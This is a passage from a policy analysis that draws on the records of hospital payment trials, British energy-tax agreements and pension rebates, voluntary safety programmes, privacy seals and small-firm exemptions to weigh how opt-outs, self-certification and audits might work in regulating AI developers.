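An AI regulator could usefully copy the order of events in the joint-replacement trial. If every large developer had to follow a new standard for two years before any could leave it, officials would know how those that left had behaved under it. Illinois could get part of this information without planning to, because its audits begin in 2028. If the state lists a qualifying federal rule after that, it will already have a record of each developer's practices under state law. That record would show where each developer started, but officials could learn how developers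 respond to the federal rule only if it were compulsory for a while.

A compulsory period would also affect developers' later choice of whether to stay. Einav and colleagues point out that hospitals had learned about their own costs and may have made investments they could not recover. A developer that had already built a testing team to meet a standard would pay less to stay than a newcomer would pay to join. So even if most developers stayed, that would not show that the standard would have attracted volunteers.

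The rise in repeat operations suggests a risk in any standard that relies on a short list of measures. For example, a developer required to keep reported incidents low might spend less on testing for dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

Starting points may not influence who joins an AI safety scheme as strongly as they did for hospitals. They mattered most there because hospitals' costs differed greatly and the payment scheme changed their behaviour only slightly. AI developers probably also differ greatly in how careful they already are, but a demanding safety standard could change their behaviour much more than the payment scheme changed that of hospitals. If some developers could meet the standard far more cheaply than others, their ability to change would have more influence on who joined.

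A similar study of AI developers would have far less data. Einav and colleagues had 1,416 hospitals and about 380,000 operations from the compulsory period alone, and every operation produced a bill. There are only a few frontier developers, and a single firm's decision could move the participation rate by 10 or 20 percentage points. A regulator could not form a useful control group from the rest, since the same state laws already cover most of them and they copy each other's methods. Developers can also keep a product out of a place whose rules they dislike, an option that hospitals mostly lacked.

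Measurement would be even harder in AI safety. The first assessment of the voluntary scheme was wrong because the forecast for a routine operation put bills about 4% too low and prices about 3% too high, and the error became clear in the 2018 data. Nobody can forecast a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe nearly that accurately, and a year without a catastrophe would provide very little evidence about whether the forecast was right.

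## What happened when Britain paid rebates to those who left a default scheme?

In the American hospital schemes, officials set prices from past bills, and hospitals could only accept or refuse them. Britain has run two large opt-outs on different terms. Under an energy tax, industries negotiated the standard they had to meet to get a discount. Under the state pension, the government offered everyone who left a rebate worth the same percentage of their earnings, whatever their age. In both cases, much of the reward went to firms or people for whom leaving cost little.

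### An energy tax with an 80% discount

The Climate Change Levy is a tax on the electricity, gas, coal and liquefied petroleum gas that businesses use. The government announced it in March 1999 and began charging it in April 2001, when it added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. In exchange, the government cut employers' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, by 0.3 percentage points. The cut helped firms with many workers, but many heavy energy users still paid more tax overall, so the government offered them a discount. A plant in an eligible industry paid only 20% of the levy, or about 3% of a typical energy bill, if it signed a Climate Change Agreement committing it to a target for energy use or carbon emissions.

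The National Audit Office's *The Climate Change Levy and Climate Change Agreements* (2007), a review by Parliament's spending watchdog, explains how the targets worked. Each industry's trade association agreed a target for 2010 with the government, and milestones every two years from 2002. Individual companies then took on their own targets. Most targets were for energy use per unit of output, so a plant that increased its output could meet its target while using more energy.

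A plant received the discount as soon as it signed. If it missed a milestone, it could lose the discount for the next two years, but it kept the money it had already saved. It faced this penalty only if its whole industry had also missed its target. In 2004, about 250 of some 4,200 participants (plants, or groups of plants sharing a target) kept the discount despite missing their own targets.

### Why the targets were easy

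Officials had to negotiate with the people who knew most about how much energy each industry could save. Their independent benchmark, a study, covered only 13 industries and used different categories from the trade associations. For the rest, officials relied heavily on the industries' own figures, and some industries were reluctant to share commercially sensitive data. The study suggested that if industry took every cost-effective measure, it could save 4 million tonnes of carbon a year beyond what it would have saved anyway. The government settled for targets of about 2.5 million tonnes.

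Each industry also chose the reference year for measuring its progress. More than two-thirds chose a year before 2000, and three chose 1990. The government allowed this partly to avoid penalising firms that had acted early, but firms could also count improvements they had made before the scheme existed. Suppose an industry's energy use per tonne of output falls by 1.5% a year without any policy. If the industry promises a 10% cut from its 1995 level, it will meet that target in 2002 without any extra effort.

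The baseline, meaning what firms would have done without the scheme, was also uncertain. The targets implied an 11% improvement in energy efficiency between 2000 and 2010, and the government expected 4.8% without them. But *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) cites two other projections for British industry, one of 9.5% and one of 11.5% that included the effect of the levy. Depending on the projection, the agreements required about 6 percentage points of extra improvement, 1.5 points, or none.

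Companies met the targets easily. In the first period 88% of participants complied, rising to 98% in the second and 99% in the third. By 2004, companies were saving 2.4 million tonnes of carbon a year more than their targets required. Some of the reported savings had little to do with efficiency. The steel industry, for example, beat its target for total energy use mostly because it was producing much less steel.

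The government tried to tighten the targets in 2004. It asked for at least 5% and got about 3%. Because of the timetable, it also had to agree the new targets before it had that year's results. Those results showed that ten industries had already beaten their new targets for 2010. Carmakers, for example, had agreed to reach 3,225 kilowatt-hours per vehicle by 2010 and were already at 2,704.

Many companies volunteered corrections to errors in their reference-year data, and some of these corrections made their targets harder to meet. But the scheme still paid for many savings that would have happened anyway. Industries reported annual savings of 4.5 million tonnes for 2006, and the government estimated through modelling that only 1.9 million of these were due to the agreements.

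The discount cost the government roughly £350 million in 2003–04, or about £180 in lost tax for each of the 1.9 million extra tonnes saved. The full levy charged businesses between £16 and £31 per tonne of carbon, depending on the fuel. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years, but the government paid a very high price for the change in behaviour. The cost to society was much lower than £180 per tonne because the lost tax was mainly a transfer to industry.

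An AI regulator that negotiated safety targets with developers would probably have the same difficulty and even less independent information about what the developers could achieve than British officials had about energy.

### What the full levy did

Martin and colleagues wanted to know how plants with agreements would have behaved if they had paid the full tax. They could not simply compare these plants with those that did pay it, because the plants that signed were older, larger and more energy-intensive. An agreement brought fixed costs, such as monitoring and trade association fees, and only plants with large energy bills saved enough tax to cover them. Signing was also more attractive to plants that already expected their energy use to fall.

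The eligibility rules made it possible to avoid this problem. At first, the government limited agreements to plants that carried out certain polluting activities, which excluded some energy-intensive plants. Making glass containers qualified, for example, but recycling them did not, although both use a lot of energy. Martin and colleagues compared how eligible and ineligible plants changed after 2001, then scaled up the difference to allow for eligible plants that had not signed. The two groups had followed similar trends before the levy began. The researchers had data on 6,886 plants up to 2004, and detailed fuel records for another, overlapping sample of 1,079.

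Paying the full levy, rather than signing an agreement, cut a plant's energy costs as a share of its output by about 17% and its electricity use by about 20%. (Martin and colleagues give 18.1% and 22.6%, which are logarithmic approximations.) A comparison that ignored how plants that signed differed from those that didn't would have put the effects at only 2% and 3%, because energy-intensive plants responded most to the tax and were also the most likely to sign. The opt-out therefore removed most of the tax from the plants that would have responded most to it.

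The evidence on carbon is weaker. Plants that paid the full levy cut their emissions by an estimated 8% relative to plants that received the rebate, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Their total energy use barely changed, so some may have replaced electricity with other fuels.

The government had justified the discount as a way to protect British industry from foreign competition. Martin and colleagues found no significant effect of the full levy on jobs, output or plant closures, although they could not rule out small losses. They calculated that if no plant had received the discount, manufacturers would have used at least 13% less electricity.

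### The case for the agreements

Ekins and Etheridge, two economists who supported the agreements, argued instead that companies beat their targets so easily because negotiating them had taught managers how much energy they were wasting. In a passage the National Audit Office quotes, they wrote that managers had persuaded the government that few cheap savings were left and then "went on to prove themselves wrong". In the audit office's own survey, 23 of 33 companies with agreements mentioned a renewed focus on energy after the government announced the levy and negotiated the targets.

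This probably did happen in some firms, but not enough to make up for the discount. If managers had learned more from agreements than from paying the full tax, plants with agreements should have improved more than the others. Martin and colleagues found that they improved less. Ekins and Etheridge also relied on official estimates of savings, which would be too high if the government had been too pessimistic about what industry would do without the agreements.

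A better defence of the agreements is that the British government may have needed the discount to pass the levy. Energy-intensive industries had lobbied hard against carbon taxes across Europe, and virtually every European government that introduced one gave them some relief. If the realistic alternative was a lower tax or none at all, the agreements look much better.

### The second round of agreements

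The government replaced the agreements in 2013. Companies that missed their new targets could pay a fee, called a buy-out, to make up the shortfall. BEIS's *Evaluation of the second Climate Change Agreements scheme* (2020), which consultants carried out for Britain's business and energy department, found that in most industries 80% to 100% of eligible firms had joined. The new targets were harder than the old ones, and only slightly more than half of participants met them in each period without paying the fee or using savings left over from earlier periods. Even so, the total amount by which companies beat their targets was larger than the total shortfall.

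The effect on electricity use also seemed to have reversed. Between 2013 and 2016, sites with agreements used at least 4% less electricity than similar sites that paid the full levy. In industries that qualified because they used a lot of energy and faced foreign competition, the difference was 11%.

Tighter targets may explain part of this change, but so may selection. The consultants left out participants whose buy-outs exceeded 20% of their emissions, about 15% of the total, because they judged that the scheme had influenced them less. Firms that struggled to meet their targets were also more likely to leave the scheme. Both would make the remaining participants look better. The consultants compared sites with others that looked similar, but had no rule like the one Martin and colleagues used, which kept some comparable plants out whether or not they wanted to join.

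The consultants also surveyed 387 participants. Among those that had taken steps to save energy, the answers suggest that about half of them would have done exactly the same without an agreement:

| What the firm would have done if it had paid the full levy | Share |
|---|---|
| All the same things, at the same time and scale | 49% |
| All the same things, but later or on a smaller scale | 20% |
| Some of them | 24% |
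| None of them | 6% |

Firms may not remember accurately why they made a decision five years earlier, and the consultants thought the answers might understate the scheme's influence. But the measured savings were also small, at 1.2 to 2.3 terawatt-hours a year, or 1% to 2% of the energy the scheme covered. BEIS's *Climate Change Agreements*, a 2020 consultation document, valued the discount at about £300 million a year, which works out at 13 to 25 pence for each kilowatt-hour saved.

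In April 2014 the government exempted metal and mineral processing from the levy altogether, with no targets attached, and this became one of the main reasons firms left the agreements. Firms have little reason to accept targets in return for relief when they can get the same relief without them.

The government still tends to announce total savings. In its press release for 2019 and 2020, it credited the scheme with cutting emissions by 6.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 13.3%, across 8,705 sites. That figure is the total reduction, not just the part the agreements caused, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. The government has since renewed the scheme again, with targets up to 2030.

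### Leaving the state pension

From 1978, British employees earned a pension linked to their wages under the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS), on top of a flat basic state pension. An employer could take its staff out of SERPS, known as contracting out, if its own pension scheme promised them roughly as much. Employer and employees then paid lower National Insurance contributions, and this reduction was called the contracted-out rebate.

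By the mid-1980s, the government was worried about what SERPS would cost when the post-war generation retired. It made SERPS less generous, and from 1988 it let individuals contract out into a personal pension, a private savings fund that provides an income in retirement. The government paid the rebate into the fund and added an incentive worth 2% of the earnings on which people paid contributions. In return, people gave up the SERPS pension they would have earned while contracted out.

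Far more people took the offer than the government had expected. A minister estimated that payments to personal pensions would cost the National Insurance fund £2,050 million in 1989–90, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. This was about £1,650 million more than the Government Actuary had allowed for, or about five times the original forecast. By December 1991, 4.6 million people had taken out personal pensions in place of SERPS (Hansard, 1992).

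Ministers called the numbers a success. In a House of Lords debate in December 1990, recorded in Hansard, Baroness Turner instead credited advertising by the firms that sold the pensions. Lord Henley, for the government, said that the changes to SERPS would save £14 billion a year by 2035. But that figure covered all the 1986 Act's changes to SERPS, including a cut in benefits, so it is not evidence that paying people to leave was worth the money.

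A table in Hansard shows that the government paid £7.7 billion into these pensions between April 1988 and March 1992. Rebates accounted for £5.3 billion, the 2% incentive for £1.8 billion and tax refunds for the rest. Some of the incentive was a windfall, because the payments in 1989–90 included incentives for 1987–88 (Hansard, 1990), although individuals could not contract out in this way until April 1988.

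### Why the young left

*Pension Reform and Economic Performance in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s* (Disney, Emmerson and Smith, 2003) reports that the people who took out personal pensions were mostly young, with a median age in the early thirties. This was because a young person's rebate had much longer to earn compound interest. A year in SERPS added a similar amount to a person's pension at any age, so the young needed less money to replace what they gave up.

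Suppose that replacing one year's SERPS pension costs £2,000 at age 65, and private funds grow 2% a year faster than wages. The amount a person must save now is £2,000 divided by 1.02 once for each year until they turn 65. The government offers everyone a rebate of £1,312, the average amount the three people below must save.

| Age | Cost of replacing the pension | Flat rebate | Gain from leaving |
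|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | £906 | £1,312 | £406 |
| 40 | £1,219 | £1,312 | £93 |
| 60 | £1,811 | £1,312 | −£499 |

If all three left, the government would break even, because it would overpay the two younger people by as much as it underpaid the oldest. But the oldest, who is 60, stays in SERPS, so the government loses £499. A flat rebate of more than £1,811 could persuade the 60-year-old to leave, but the government would then pay the 25-year-old twice the value of the pension they gave up.

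People who contracted out could also rejoin SERPS, and until the mid-1990s the terms gave them a reason to do so later in life. In the example, the 25-year-old would do best to take the rebate until about age 44 and then rejoin. The government would pay too much in the early years and provide the pension itself in the years when it was most expensive.

Disney and colleagues conclude from this that if people leave only when they gain by it, and their gain comes at the government's expense, the government can never fully recover what it pays them. A rebate set exactly at the cost of the lost pension would avoid the loss but would give nobody a financial reason to leave. Disney and colleagues find plenty of evidence that successive governments preferred to pay too much rather than too little.

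Not everyone who left gained. About a million people gave up an employer's pension scheme, or declined to join one, in favour of a personal pension. Many of them had received bad advice, and insurance companies had advertised the new pensions heavily. By August 1999, firms had offered more than £2.6 billion in compensation to some 400,000 people, or about £6,500 each. Salespeople had done much of the persuading, and they were paid for selling pensions whether or not the buyer was better off. Economic models of opt-outs usually assume that people work out what they stand to gain before they choose.

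At first, the rebate also did little to increase saving. Disney and colleagues estimate that personal pensions added less than £0.5 billion to household saving in 1988–89. Most of the money going into them was the rebate, and people who felt richer because of it may have saved less elsewhere. Ten years later the figure was close to £2 billion, because employees and employers were contributing much more of their own money.

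### Matching the rebate to age

Tony Newton, the social security secretary, told Parliament in April 1990 that the "overwhelming bulk" of the cost was the ordinary rebate, not the incentive (Hansard, 1990). He was right, but this made the problem harder to fix, because abolishing the incentive would have saved less than a quarter of the cost, and the rebate alone could still be worth more to a young person than the pension it replaced.

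The government began to adjust for age in 1993, when it cut the incentive to 1% and restricted it to people aged 30 or over. According to estimates in Hansard (1993), the cost of personal pension rebates and incentives then fell from £2.65 billion in 1993–94 to £1.80 billion in 1994–95.

From April 1997, the government made the rebate itself rise with age, which gave older people less reason to return to the state scheme. The change applied to personal pensions and to employers' money purchase schemes, in which each member has an individual fund. The lowest rate for the employers' schemes was 3.1%, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a think tank.

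Personal pension rebates remained expensive after they became age-related. Projections in Hansard (1998) put their cost at £2.22 billion in 1999–2000, slightly more than before the change. Disney and colleagues, using Treasury figures, put it at £2.7 billion. They estimate that all forms of contracting out cost £8.8 billion that year, or 1% of national income, and raised National Insurance rates by 2.5 to 3 percentage points.

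Employers' salary-related schemes kept a flat rebate. In the late 1990s it was 4.6% of earnings, with 1.6 points going to the employee and 3.0 to the employer, according to the economist Blake. A flat rate did less damage there because the employer contracted out for the whole scheme, so older members left SERPS along with younger ones. An employer with an unusually young workforce still gained, but individual employees could not contract out only in the years that suited them. The law also required the government to review this rebate at least every five years against what it cost schemes to provide equivalent benefits, according to the Government Actuary's *Contracting out*.

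Adjusting the rebate for age did not account for differences in earnings. In the early 2000s, the government replaced SERPS with the State Second Pension, which it planned to turn into a flat amount for everyone, while the rebate would still rise with earnings. Disney and colleagues pointed out that this would give higher earners a strong reason to leave and lower earners a strong reason to stay, because both would give up the same pension but higher earners would receive a larger rebate.

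The same thing would happen if AI developers that passed a safety audit received a rebate set as a percentage of their revenue. A large developer would receive a larger rebate than a small one that had to do the same work to pass.

The government eventually gave up on finding the right rebate and abolished contracting out for personal pensions and other money purchase schemes in April 2012. The Government Actuary's Department's *Review of rebates and reduced rates of National Insurance contributions* (2011), meant to cover 2012 to 2017, therefore dealt only with employers' salary-related schemes. Contracting out ended for those too in April 2016, when a single flat-rate state pension replaced the basic and earnings-related pensions for new pensioners, so they no longer had a separate earnings-related scheme to contract out of.

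## Have voluntary safety programmes attracted safer firms or riskier ones?

Many voluntary safety programmes reward members with fewer inspections, smaller fines or a seal to show customers, rather than a known sum of money like Britain's energy discount and pension rebate. Some of these programmes have attracted safer firms and others riskier ones. Those that accepted members' claims without checking them mostly did worse, but researchers have compared too few programmes to be sure that this was the reason.

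### Workplaces that inspectors leave alone

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, has run the Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. Members are exempt from routine inspections, although OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. They also get a flag and a listing on OSHA's website.

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel proposes tax credits for AI safety research, a presidential medal, and a charter that would give AI developers with good safety practices priority for government contracts and simpler compliance. As evidence that public recognition works, Arbel cites members of OSHA's voluntary safety programme, whose injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages.

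That figure is weak evidence of what the programme achieved, because a workplace normally needs a below-average injury rate to get in. According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by Congress's audit agency, an applicant must also have had a full safety system for at least a year, with no open enforcement action and no wilful violations in the previous three years. Three to five OSHA staff then spend about four days at the site.

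Suppose an industry has ten factories of equal size, with yearly injury rates of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 per 100 workers. The average is 3. If the four factories below that average join the programme and change nothing, the members' average is 1.5, 50% below the industry's. OSHA could then report the same figure that Arbel cites, although the programme had prevented no injuries.

To measure the effect, OSHA would have to compare members with similar workplaces that did not join, and GAO found that OSHA had not. OSHA had paid the polling firm Gallup to survey members in 2005, but only 34% completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. OSHA officials told GAO that they needed no further study because members' low injury rates were the best measure of success.

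Comparing members' injury rates before and after they joined could mislead too. Since 2008, a workplace has qualified if its latest yearly rate is below the industry average for any one of the three most recent years. A factory with 100 workers that averages three injuries a year, matching its industry's rate, would have two or fewer in about 42% of years by chance. If it joined after one of those years, its rate would probably rise, and the programme would seem to have made it more dangerous. In 2008, 39% of members had about 100 workers or fewer, so this could affect many of them.

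Some of the reported rates were also wrong. At 35% of the sites for which GAO had data, the reported rate differed from the one OSHA noted when it visited. One site reported no injuries for a year in which its rate was 1.7. Some employees said managers used the programme's requirements to press them not to report injuries.

Deaths are harder to hide than injuries. GAO counted 32 deaths at member sites between January 2003 and August 2008, or roughly one a year for every 100,000 workers, compared with about four in the country as a whole. The comparison is crude because members work in a different mix of industries and OSHA's list of deaths may be incomplete. Still, it suggests that members were safer than average and weren't just underreporting injuries.

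OSHA was less effective at removing members that no longer qualified. In 2007, 12% of members had a three-year injury rate above their industry's average, and one had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. The 32 deaths occurred at 30 sites. Five withdrew, and OSHA put another five on probation for a year and let 17 stay until their next scheduled review. Investigations at the other three were still open. One site kept its place in the top tier after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

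OSHA's recruitment targets may have contributed to this. The agency gave its regional offices yearly quotas for new members, and membership doubled from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. An official who has to recruit members has little reason to look for grounds to remove them. In June 2009 OSHA promised to address the problems GAO had found, according to the Department of Labor. But a 2013 audit by the department's inspector general, *Voluntary Protection Program*, again found OSHA's controls insufficient. Members with above-average injury rates had stayed in for up to six years, according to Safety News Alert's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient controls over Voluntary Protection Program*.

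Most of the programme's members could join because they were already safe, so it probably selected firms on their existing level of safety. That would help if the aim were to free inspectors to visit more dangerous workplaces. But admitting one member takes 12 to 20 days of staff time, and OSHA has to review each member again every three to five years. Exempting a safe workplace also frees little inspection time, because with some 8.6 million workplaces in the country, it would rarely have had a routine inspection anyway. GAO warned that the programme's growth was reducing the resources available for checking everyone else. Arbel argues that positive incentives are cheap and don't rule out other measures, but a small AI regulator that had to vet applicants for a charter could face the same trade-off.

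### The chemical industry's promise

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had been falling for a decade, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

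The codes required effort but not results. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members could hope for a better reputation and, after an accident, could argue that they had followed accepted practice.

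In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, about 1,500 firms in all. They took each plant's toxic emissions from government records for 1987 to 1996 and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

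Firms that polluted more than expected and firms in dirtier parts of the industry were more likely to be members in 1990. Members also tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) divided the members into two groups. Leaders such as Dow and DuPont were willing to pay to improve the industry's reputation because they had so much at stake in it, while dirtier firms joined for the protection that membership offered.

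Members did not clean up any faster than other firms. If they had, attracting dirty firms could have been a success, because those firms have the most pollution to cut. After allowing for size and other differences, King and Lenox found that once the programme began, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members. They suggest that the programme may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it.

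The evidence that members did worse is weaker. Members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for characteristics of each firm that stayed the same over time. This test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Members may also have looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox measured a plant's size by its number of employees, so a plant that produced more per worker would seem to pollute too much for its size. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. Another possibility is that firms joined for other reasons, since Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association. Nash, who has studied such codes, lists lobbying among the benefits these associations provide. A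 dirty firm has more to fear from new environmental laws, so it might have joined for the lobbying and accepted the codes as a condition of membership.

In a similar case, the ski industry's Sustainable Slopes charter had no outside oversight, specific standards or penalties. According to High Country News, a study by Jorge Rivera of George Washington University found that members were more likely than other resorts to do poorly on a scorecard compiled by conservation groups.

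By 2002 the chemical industry had tightened Responsible Care, replacing its codes with a new management system and adding compulsory security rules with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The results for 1990 to 1996 therefore describe only the first version of the programme.

### Seals for websites

Firms could reliably fake prestige with the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Arbel argues that firms can game tax credits but cannot reliably fake prestige, which may be true of a medal that only three organisations a year can win. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy seals, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mostly on sites' own accounts of how they handled personal data. Its smaller competitor BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 and also required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau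 (a body that handles complaints about businesses) and have a satisfactory record there.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board Edelman sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

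By SiteAdvisor's tests, 5.4% of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. One certified site sent 485 emails a week, directly or through others, to an address a tester gave it. Complex sites can fail more tests than simple ones, but certified sites still did worse when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. If those changes were substantial, the certification process might have improved these sites even if they were still worse than average. Edelman's comparison cannot show whether it did, just as OSHA's 50% figure cannot show that its programme works.

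Part of the disagreement was about what the seal meant. TRUSTe's rules dealt mainly with whether a site described its handling of personal data and kept to that description. They did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid bundling spyware with a download. Visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of honesty. The Illinois audit covers only a developer's own procedures, so a developer that passes it could benefit from a similar misunderstanding.

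TRUSTe also did little to discipline its members. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and the time of Edelman's research, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The quality of TRUSTe's membership seems to have fallen as it grew. Judged by how their sites behaved when Edelman tested them, none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Reputable companies had founded TRUSTe, partly to head off government regulation, and later applicants could take advantage of the reputation those companies had given it. A seal for AI developers could decline in the same way if the first recipients were the most careful developers and the issuer then relaxed its checks to attract more customers.

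BBBOnLine did better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287, or 1%. But if its members had been no better than other sites, a group that size would still have included three or fewer untrustworthy sites about 7% of the time, and Edelman's own tests found no statistically significant difference. BBBOnLine's stricter checks also limited its growth. It built up a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

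### Programmes that checked or expelled members

In 2003, Lenox and the policy researcher Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes to look for the effect of discipline. According to Lenox's summary of the results, they studied more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier firms, and another cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting dirty firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not.

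The explanation is plausible, because a dirty firm gains little from joining a programme that will soon publicly expel it. But Lenox describes the link as speculation, and a comparison of four programmes from different industries cannot rule out other causes, such as an industry's reputation. According to Nash, trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. The chemical industry needed a code because of its bad reputation, and a dirty firm there had more to gain from membership than in a less notorious industry.

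Outside certification may have a similar effect to expulsion. ISO 14001, an international standard, requires an organisation to have a system for managing its environmental impact. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limits on emissions, but factories must pass an independent audit to be certified. In a 2006 working paper, *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School studied thousands of American factories and found that the standard had attracted those with better environmental records. The factories that adopted it then improved more than similar ones that did not.

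The contrast with Responsible Care suggests that a standard for management systems can attract good firms if somebody independent checks that they comply. Toffel's evidence that the standard also made factories improve is less certain. Matching factories on their past records makes the comparison fairer, but a manager who seeks a certificate may already have been planning to cut pollution.

### Relief for firms that report themselves

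Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced the punitive part of fines under its Audit Policy for firms that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. The policy resembles the relief from liability that a White House task force recommended in November 2026 to encourage companies to report AI-related cyberattacks.

Firms used the policy mostly to disclose minor violations. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* cites a 2004 study by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who examined every case in the policy's public docket from 1994 to 1999. More than 90% of the violations that firms disclosed concerned reporting or record-keeping, such as failing to file a form. Inspectors found a different mix of violations.

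A cautious company could be expected to disclose minor violations more readily than serious ones. Disclosing a missing form carries little risk and shows goodwill, but disclosing a serious leak can lead to lawsuits that the EPA cannot prevent. An AI agency that offered relief for disclosure might receive many reports of late paperwork and few of dangerous failures, unless it limited the relief to serious incidents.

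*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that reported a violation and committed to policing themselves later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had treated a self-report as a sign of good management and moved enforcement resources away from these firms. Toffel and Short conclude that this reduced scrutiny seemed justified.

In an earlier draft, from 2008, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators examined them less closely. But they found strong evidence of these effects only among facilities with clean compliance records, and none among those with a history of problems.

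The fall in toxic releases is better evidence of improvement than a fall in recorded violations would be, because regulators find fewer violations at facilities they inspect less. But a firm might start reporting its violations because it has just hired a better safety manager, who would have reduced its pollution even without the policy.

If AI developers behave the same way, a regulator would have good reason to inspect a developer less after a self-report only if the developer already had a clean record. There are few AI developers and their history is short, so the regulator would have trouble telling which records were clean. It could still reduce the penalty for the reported incident, since that does not require trusting the developer in future.

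### Which features made the difference?

| Programme | Who checked members | Who joined | Did members then improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs | OSHA staff, on site | Workplaces with low reported injury rates | No reliable study |
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | The firms themselves | Dirtier firms | No faster than non-members |
| TRUSTe | Mostly the sites themselves | Less trustworthy sites | Edelman did not measure this |
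| BBBOnLine | BBBOnLine and local bureaus | Possibly more trustworthy sites | Edelman did not measure this |
| ISO 14001 | Independent auditors | Cleaner factories | Yes, compared with similar factories |
| EPA Audit Policy | The EPA, for each disclosure | Firms with mostly minor violations | Yes, but perhaps only those with clean records |

The best-supported lesson is that programmes with weak checks can attract worse firms than average. Studies found this among chemical firms, ski resorts and websites, and the chemical and website studies each covered more than a thousand firms or sites. Theory also predicts this, because a careless firm can join such a programme almost as easily as a careful one.

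We have less evidence that stronger checks would have reversed the result. Members of OSHA's programme were safer mainly because it required a low injury rate, so their good record is weak evidence that its visits helped. The closest comparison available is between TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, which both sold privacy seals to websites at about the same time, but it depends on three bad sites. The studies of ISO 14001 and Responsible Care differ in period and method as well as programme.

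A credible government threat may also matter. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police their own safety. It twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite research that judged the institute highly successful, but they note that nuclear operators were fewer and faced less competition than chemical firms. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete much harder. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King names outside pressure and impartial checks as two things that effective programmes share.

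The case for expulsion is the least certain, because having mostly clean members may be a cause of expulsion rather than a result of it. A programme whose members are mostly clean loses little by expelling a dirty one. But if the dirty firms are among its largest members, as they may have been in Responsible Care, the association could lose much of its income and influence by expelling them.

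## What happens when firms are exempt because they are small?

A threshold exemption applies automatically, but firms can still influence whether they qualify because they have some control over their size. A firm near the threshold can limit its growth, or its owners can split it into two companies that each fall below the threshold. Customers can also move from regulated firms to exempt ones, which may charge less because they have no compliance costs. This can shift harmful work to exempt firms even if no firm has changed its size on purpose.

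### Firms that stayed small

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, cites evidence from several fields that exemptions for small firms affect how large firms grow. Some French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied how these rules distort firm sizes. In the United States, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies stayed small to avoid the stricter financial reporting duties of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

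Holder, Karim and Robin (2013) compared the exempt American companies with companies only moderately larger than the threshold, and found that the exempt ones produced worse financial reports. This is a fairer comparison than one with very large companies, but it doesn't prove that the exemption made reporting worse. If companies with something to hide were the most eager to stay small, the exempt group would have reported badly anyway.

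Work can also move to small plants that have no formal exemption. American inspectors rarely visited small plants, and Becker and Henderson (2000) found signs that production had shifted to new small plants and that this shift had made the air dirtier.

### Kaplow's model

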